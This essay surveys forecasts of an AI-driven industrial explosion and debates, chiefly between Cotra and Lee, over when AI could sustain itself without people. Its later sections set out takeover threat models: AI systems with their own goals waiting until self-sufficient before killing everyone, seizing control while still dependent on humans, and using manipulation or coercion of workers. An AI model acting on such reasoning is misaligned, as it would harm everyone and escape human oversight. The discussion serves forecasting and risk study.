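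In the table, Binder assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive throughout a construction project, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of building. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

Consumption is the hardest cost to predict because it depends on what the machines' owners want. The last row uses one standard economic model of saving. In the later article, Binder estimates that if an economy reinvested half its output, both the economy and the flow of goods to people would double every 20 months.

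### How the calculation treats wear and repair

The government's depreciation figures are based on the ages at which firms retire their equipment. In Binder's main calculation, a machine therefore wears out at the same yearly rate whether it runs for one shift or three. That is reasonable for a pipeline, which corrodes even when idle, but not for a gearbox, which wears mainly through use.

Binder estimates that if all wear rose in proportion to use, the growth rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower with plants running around the clock, and about 9 points lower with no downtime. With free labour, the rates would fall from 0.85 to 0.825 and from 1.38 to 1.29, respectively. The effect is small because average wear is low, probably around 7% a year judging by these adjustments. Even tripling that wear would lower the around-the-clock rate only to about 0.71.

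However, those retirement ages come from machines that people maintained. A pump that lasts 20 years with a good technician might last five with a robot that misses small leaks. On the other hand, firms also retire equipment because something better comes along, which wouldn't happen in a model with no new technology.

The calculation includes repair work but doesn't treat it as a separate process that can fail. Spare parts and outside repair services count as purchases, and the wages of a factory's own technicians count as labour. In the model, robots and AI do this labour at the standard cost, so in effect they diagnose and fix everything that people do now. Binder also expects robots to do maintenance faster than human crews. The model therefore assumes, without showing, that robots and AI can do all the maintenance without people, and so do Davidson and Hadshar's estimates.

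How long the robots last could matter more than average wear. Binder's $30,000 robot replaces about $280,000 of wages a year. If it ran nonstop and lasted 50,000 hours, replacing it would cost about $5,300 a year. If it lasted 1,250 hours, the best endurance figure for a humanoid in a factory, each job would need seven new robots a year, costing $210,000. Labour would then be far from free, and growth would probably fall much of the way towards the rates in the tenfold-cost column. Humanoids may well last much longer than 1,250 hours.

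Fast growth also favours machines that cost less to build, even if they need more upkeep or replacement. In the one-good economy, a machine that cost 20% less to build but wore out twice as fast would raise the growth rate from 1.15 to 1.36. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for such savings, removes offices and driver's cabs, and returns to production methods from as far back as 1947 that used less machinery and more labour. With these changes, Binder's central estimate of the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months. The upper end is speculative, partly because the AI model Claude estimated the possible savings on each kind of equipment without measurements to support them.

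### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at that rate. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift to the right mix with 71 broader sectors, starting when full automation becomes possible. In the model, a planner chooses where to invest but can't let anyone's consumption fall below its present level.

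Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Energy takes longest, since it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Binder uses energy as the best single measure of the economy's size. With plants running around the clock, half of output available for investment and a six-month delay, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If only 30% of output is available for investment and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

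Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts saves a few months at most. Much of the capital that a fast-growing economy wouldn't need is housing, which is of little use for building factories. People still need most of the rest.

The number of robots in the model passes 20 million around the fourth year. That is far more than the present supply of reducers allows, but it roughly fits the 10- to 30-fold expansion that Denain and Rivière consider plausible if demand surges.

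### The three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages. Davidson and Hadshar expect the explosion to begin after AI has automated most mental work, because physical work is more varied and AI has less data to learn it from.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a camera and get advice through an earpiece, and AI also reorganises the factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that former office workers would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round to a tenfold increase in output. Each factor is uncertain, and doubling the workforce seems especially hard in countries where most people already do manual work. In maintenance at this stage, AI might diagnose the fault and a person might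 fit the part.

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and the number of robots doubles about once a year. Forethought reaches this figure in two ways:

1. **From factories.** US manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, so it took about two years to produce its own worth. Human labour accounts for roughly half the cost of production, but automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the second effect to outweigh the first. Better management by AI might make growth two to four times faster. They conclude that doubling would take about a year or less.
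2. **From robots.** A $100,000 humanoid that did six times the work of a $40,000-a-year labourer would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories, and building them in a hurry, would stretch this to one or two years. Cheap AI labour could then halve the cost of making robots, which brings the estimate back to about a year.

Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the second method. They also suggest at the end of their appendix that the first doublings would take "a few years", so a year is nearer the fast end of their range. Their result agrees with Binder's but isn't independent support for it, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

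They expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things almost atom by atom. Smaller things can copy themselves faster, so Forethought uses animals to estimate the maximum speed. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison favors fast estimates, because rats eat food that other organisms have already made and so have low closure by the standard applied to factories.

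A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggested a slower limit, which is that a solar-powered factory can't double before its panels have collected enough energy to make a second set. Another commenter replied that this limits current panels but isn't a law of physics, since some living plants double in a day or two.

### Would anyone want so much?

Weak demand has held back robot production before, and could again. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a rich American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But an economy that doubled every year would reach that level in under four years, and would then need other sources of demand to keep growing at full speed.

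Binder expects rivalry between countries and companies to drive reinvestment, since any that reinvested less would soon fall behind. This is a prediction about politics that input-output tables can't test. Governments might also restrict the robots, though Binder thinks the permissive ones would then grow richer and tempt the others to follow.

### Queues for equipment and chips

Buyers can wait years for a large power transformer, which seems too slow for an economy that doubles every year. Most of that wait is a queue for factory space, so Binder counts only the time it takes to make one, about three months. Leaving out the queue is fair for an economy that has already built enough transformer factories, but buyers would still face it during the transition.

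Chips are harder to dismiss. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that chip plants can take several years to build, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of advanced chips in 2024. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points to a bottleneck further up the supply chain. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It can make about 65 a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months, and its suppliers have limits too. To keep pace with an economy growing at 0.79 a year, production would need to reach about 3,400 machines a year after five years.

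Better planning can't remove all the physical work. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even a perfect analyst would have to run real silicon wafers through a plant to find the cause of defects. Chip plants are also short of people to repair their equipment.

In reply to a similar concern, Binder, posting as djbinder, argued that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs and that investing more in the sector can offset long lead times. The arithmetic supports this. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, a three-year delay makes a good about six times as costly. If chip-making equipment were 2% of all capital, the delay would slow the whole economy by only about a tenth.

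But the reply works only if more money buys more chips. Binder also conceded that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck, and the data make this quite likely. Figures on how much capital an industry needs exist for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder applied them to 398 narrower sectors. The figure used for a chip plant is therefore an average for a wider group of electronics makers. The calculation also assumes no trade, so it treats the machines that America buys from ASML as if American industry could make them by its usual methods.

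The third part of the series gives each sector its own delays, including extra time to bring a new chip plant into operation. Binder found that these delays hardly changed the growth rate, but also assumed that AI cuts those start-up times to about a third. The case for a bottleneck is also incomplete, because its strongest constraints apply to a world with very capable AI but no humanoid robots. The remaining question is how quickly robots could learn to build and repair the most complicated machines in the economy.

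### Tasks that robots can't do

The largest assumption is that robots will be competent at every task. Binder argues that this would follow from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. An AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, and people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s. This shows that the hardware can do many kinds of work, but the remotely driven repair robots in Sevimli's test did only a job their designers had planned for.

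A few skills that machines lack could greatly slow growth. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks in which the weakest links limit total output. If no further tasks are automated in their model, productivity growth falls sharply, even though machines keep improving at the tasks they already do.

Binder argues that people freed from other work could do whatever the robots couldn't. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. This assumes that the freed workers could learn the tasks robots can't do, which is more plausible for packing boxes than for repairing an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

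The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, writing in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who forecast slow growth may be right if full automation never happens.

Binder's answer about the missing tasks also works only while there are people to do them. If the one missing task in 20 is repairing chip-making equipment, an economy with human technicians could still grow 20-fold. Without those technicians, it could make no new chips once the equipment broke down.

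## Could an AI-run industrial base survive without people?

If the chip plants broke down for good, the AI running the robots would eventually stop too, because it runs on chips. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, proposes a test of whether AI still depends on people. She counts a population of AI systems as self-sufficient if, after everyone on Earth suddenly died, it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely, using the chips, power plants, factories and robots it already had.

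The test matters because some researchers fear that AI systems with their own goals might kill everyone. Systems that did so before they were self-sufficient would lose the human support they depend on. An AI that wants to keep running therefore has a reason to wait, but an AI might not wait if it misjudged how much it needed people or did not care about surviving.

Self-sufficiency depends on what firms have deployed as well as on what AI can do. Cotra gives the example of an AI that could run power plants but has never done so because people still run them. If the people died, the AI might not get enough robots into place before the grid failed, though it might also find a creative solution.

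### Staying on, replacing parts and growing

An AI population could pass part of Cotra's test and fail the rest. The easiest part is staying powered for a while. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries might run for some time with few repairs, while one that relied on a gas plant would shut down soon after its gas supply stopped.

To last indefinitely, an AI-run industrial base would have to replace everything that wears out. If 5% of its chips failed each year and none were replaced, about half would still work after 13 years. The robots would probably fail first, since even one that lasted 50,000 hours would wear out in under six years if it ran nonstop. The AI systems could start with some steps not yet automated when people disappeared, but they would have to fill those gaps before their existing machines failed.

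Growth would be even harder. At first the AI systems could make their software more efficient to run more copies on the same chips. Then they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Cotra adds that growth over many orders of magnitude would take new sources of energy and materials, protection against geomagnetic storms, and ways to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry. To grow that much, the AI systems would have to go well beyond existing science.

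In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) grades an industry by how much its output would fall without people. At present, output in every major sector would fall by 100%. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce some output, "parity" when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left.

Even a much less productive industrial base might sustain a smaller AI population. Suppose factories make enough chips each year to equal 40% of those in use, and 5% of chips fail each year. If people disappeared and output fell by 95%, the factories would make only 2% of the original stock each year. The stock would shrink to 40% of its original size, where failures would match production. It could stay there as long as worn chip plant equipment and robots were also repaired or replaced, but it couldn't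 grow.

### The case for self-sufficiency within ten years

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten, counting from January 2026. Her case rests on three premises:

1. Robots will be able to do every physical task that the AI's hardware depends on, including repairs that nobody planned for.
2. AI will have the knowledge that human staff have now, or be able to work it out.
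3. Firms will deploy both along the whole supply chain, from the mines to the data centres.

If all three hold, people become unnecessary, provided there are enough robots and they last long enough to maintain each other.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, doubts every one of these premises. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate moderated by Clara Collier, he and Cotra discussed what would have to happen before AI could be self-sufficient. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

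### Hands

Lee argues that today's humanoids can't handle objects nearly as well as people can. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing looks more impressive but is easier for a robot. Collier mentions a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot.

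Cotra suspects that the robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do, as she thinks was true of self-driving cars. Robots might also make up for poor touch with other sensors, as some self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lasers. She wonders whether engineers could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

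The remote-control experiments described earlier give Cotra's view some support, because a person can do more with a robot's body than the robot's own software can. But people also struggled with some of the repairs.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can now perform about three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. They can do little of the work in general repair jobs, even in highly controlled settings, and a self-sufficient system would need that work most.

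Progress has also been slow. Each year, robots have become able to do about 2% of the physical work that they previously couldn't. At that rate, more than a fifth of physical tasks would still be beyond them in ten years. Cotra's forecast therefore requires much faster progress than in the past, which she expects AI to bring about.

### Durability and numbers

A robot with good hands would still be of little use if it kept breaking. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. He also cites Starship's lunch-delivery robots, which are simple boxes on wheels. They seemed to work well when he saw them six years before the debate, but they still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that the labour needed to maintain them is part of the reason.

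Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee said that the fall in manufacturing cost would be predictable, but the improvement in reliability would not. Waymo's cars could handle 99% of situations long before they could handle 99.99%, and nobody could tell in advance how long that improvement would take.

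If production doubled every year from the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, the total would pass 10 million in 2034, within Cotra's ten years, and 100 million in 2037, ignoring wear. Production in 2034 would use about 16 times the present supply of planetary reducers, an expansion within the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible if demand surges. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, and he doesn't think the prototype exists yet.

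The more robots the system needs, the more their durability matters. Lee concedes that if a thousand robots were enough, an AI could get by with ones that broke down every week by constantly repairing or replacing them. But if 10 million robots each wore out one elbow motor a week, they would need 520 million replacement motors a year. Making that many motors would probably be harder than installing them.

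### Jobs scattered across the world

Many of the jobs that need people are spread thinly across the world. Lee's examples are mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone still has to be there to do the rest.

This makes it hard to reduce the number of people in proportion to the hours of human work. If 10,000 sites each needed one person present at all hours, and everyone worked 40 hours a week, the sites would need 42,000 people in total, even if most of them had almost nothing to do.

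Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs as a group, rather than engineers automating them one by one. She compares this with software, where engineers wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, but one broad kind of training later produced AI that could write code, hold conversations and answer history questions. If physical skills develop in the same way, a robot could learn to splice cables without anyone having designed it for that job. The analogy works less well for access than for skill, because the robot still has to fit into the crawl space.

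### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge isn't in any textbook.

Cotra has two replies:

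- **Training:** firms will already have trained AI on this know-how, because automating the work of a chip plant's staff is profitable.
- **Learning:** AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

The training would have to happen while the experts were still there to learn from. Learning afterwards would take time and ruin wafers, but the delay would not necessarily be fatal. Even if restarting production took 20 years, about 36% of the chips would still work at the 5% annual failure rate assumed above. However, robots need chips too, so the AI systems would need a way to keep them running during those years without new chips.

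### The last 1%

Firms may have little reason to remove their last workers. Lee expects them to keep using specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, and to hire people to carry parts, unload trucks and fix breakdowns. He suspects that most of the routine work in chip plants is already automated, and that the staff are there largely because machines sometimes need fixing. Saving their salaries might not be worth much if the plant ran no faster without them.

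Cotra replied that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC can make, so anything that helps build and staff new plants will be very profitable. She has also written that rules and company culture are unlikely to delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology works. If suppliers are slow to automate, AI companies could take over their work.

This answer is persuasive for chip plants, but less so for the makers of the thousands of minor products that chip plants buy. Collier raised this problem, and Cotra again answered by pointing to general-purpose robots. If a robot can already do most jobs, a small supplier can use it without paying to develop its own.

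Price is currently a large obstacle. Robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and Anthropic estimates that it would take 40 years for that share to reach 10% if prices followed past trends. The Korean article *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) reports that prices have fallen by about 3% a year. It also reports that robots can weld, but that automating the surrounding work as well, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a person.

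The 40 years could be much shorter if production grew faster. Output of robot arms has been doubling about every eight years, so a 3% annual fall in price amounts to roughly 22% per doubling. If prices depend on the number of robots made, five doublings would lower them as much as 40 years at the current rate. If production doubled every year, that would take five years. This is only a rough guide, because the price and production trends may cover different kinds of robot.

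Lee's argument about incentives is also limited, because firms might keep many workers whom AI could replace in an emergency, just as Waymo paid delivery drivers to close doors that a motor could have closed. Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure how irreplaceable the remaining people are, and no firm would send everyone home for years to find out.

### Other forecasts

Other people's forecasts are mostly about related but different events. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Ege Erdil's median forecast for "full automation" as 2040. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his date is only a few years after Cotra's ten-year mark. But "full automation" could mean that machines do nearly all paid work, or that they could carry on if everyone died.

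Erdil's forecast has changed considerably since 2025, when he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected full automation of remote work alone to take about another 30 years. He now expects that in 2027 AI will control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. That would be a useful sign of progress in robots' dexterity, but repairing a chip-making machine is much harder.

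*The Autofac Era* is much more optimistic about speed, predicting that AI will be able to automate almost all mental labour within three years and almost all physical labour one or two years later. The lag comes from the time needed to build robots and from resistance by workers. In this forecast, people would still direct the AI.

Cotra expects AI to take over AI research first and its own production afterwards. She thinks AI is close to being able to advance AI research by itself, however slowly, and could be better off without human researchers within about five years of April 2026. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she expects the resulting AI to learn skills such as mining and chip-making from far less data than today's systems need. Automating its own production would then mainly require making enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

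The main disagreement is therefore over how long the physical work takes once AI is clever enough. *The Autofac Era* allows a year or two for it. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities within ten years, but he expects the robot bodies to take decades.

### How many people does AI still need?

Cotra also suggests tracking a weaker milestone, the number of people needed to sustain an AI population of a given size. She guesses that tens of millions are needed today, and Lee agreed. The number would have to drop by about 63% every year to fall from 20 million to 1,000 in ten years.

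She asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people, wearing head cameras and following instructions through earpieces, might soon be enough. Lee thought a society in which AI made all the major decisions and people did the physical work could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because there are so many jobs scattered around the world.

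Cotra wants someone to replace these guesses by mapping the whole AI supply chain, recording what people and robots do at each stage, and repeating this as automation spreads. Anthropic's study covers part of this, but it measures shares of tasks across American jobs, not the number of people AI depends on.

The input-output tables behind Binder's growth estimates could be a rough starting point, since they show how many workers chip plants and power companies support directly and indirectly. That count would include accountants and advertisers, whom a self-sustaining AI population would not need, and leave out the farmers and doctors who keep the necessary workers alive. If each necessary worker needed half of another person's labour for food, housing and medicine, and the people providing it needed the same support, the total would double.

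### Control before independence

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while they still depended on people for physical work, and that they might use manipulation or coercion to get the machinery they lacked.

AI systems can already direct people in practice. *Teleoperated Humans* (Kaufman, 2026) describes how an AI coding tool guided Kaufman through getting an app into Apple's Mac App Store. The AI worked out the steps and did most of the technical work, while Kaufman followed its instructions, which included registering as a developer and recording a video. Kaufman expects the same arrangement to spread to physical jobs, with AI watching through cameras in workers' glasses.

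The best candidates are jobs that require a lot of expert knowledge but only fairly simple movements and no split-second timing. Kaufman suggests mechanics, electricians, and heating and cooling technicians. These are largely the repair jobs that robots do badly, so a shortage of capable robots might not hold AI back for long. If novices could do 90% of a trade this way, its former professionals could concentrate on the remaining 10%. Kaufman thinks this would be mostly bad for the world because it would speed up AI development and leave less time to prepare for the risks.

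Lee hopes that people would refuse to take orders from an AI that ran society. Tens of millions of necessary workers would have a good deal of power if they refused together. But they might not know they were working for an AI, or might need the wages. Refusal gets harder to organise as the number of necessary workers falls. Cotra points out that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it could manage with a few willing helpers or victims of coercion.

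An older Cold Takes essay, *AI could defeat all of us combined*, argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could still gain the upper hand by outnumbering people and controlling more resources.

Forecasts of AI taking control can therefore be much earlier than forecasts of AI becoming self-sufficient without contradicting them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year unless development slows. Lee could accept that estimate and still think AI would need human technicians for another 50 years.

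### Machines more like bacteria

Cotra's forecast also allows for a route that needs few humanoids. Very capable AI in a data centre might direct people and robots in biology laboratories to make small, partly biological machines that could copy themselves. She imagines these machines might eventually replicate within hours, using common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and run the AI's code.

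Living cells show that something tiny can make all its own parts from simple materials, which no factory has done. Cells also repair themselves, and Lee uses this as an argument against robots, since a steel finger doesn't heal as a human one does. He suggests that matching the human body might take a completely different kind of technology. Cotra replies that AI might develop that technology and skip the robots.

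If such machines existed, making enough of them could be quick. One gram that doubled every day would become a million tons in 40 days if it didn't run short of energy or materials. The difficulty is inventing them. A bacterium can copy itself but can't run a modern AI or mend a power line, and nobody has a design for a self-copying machine that could. Lee doesn't rule out such an invention but thinks the research might take decades. Cotra thinks it is hard to be confident that the invention is very unlikely, because that depends on what AI far more intelligent than any person could discover.
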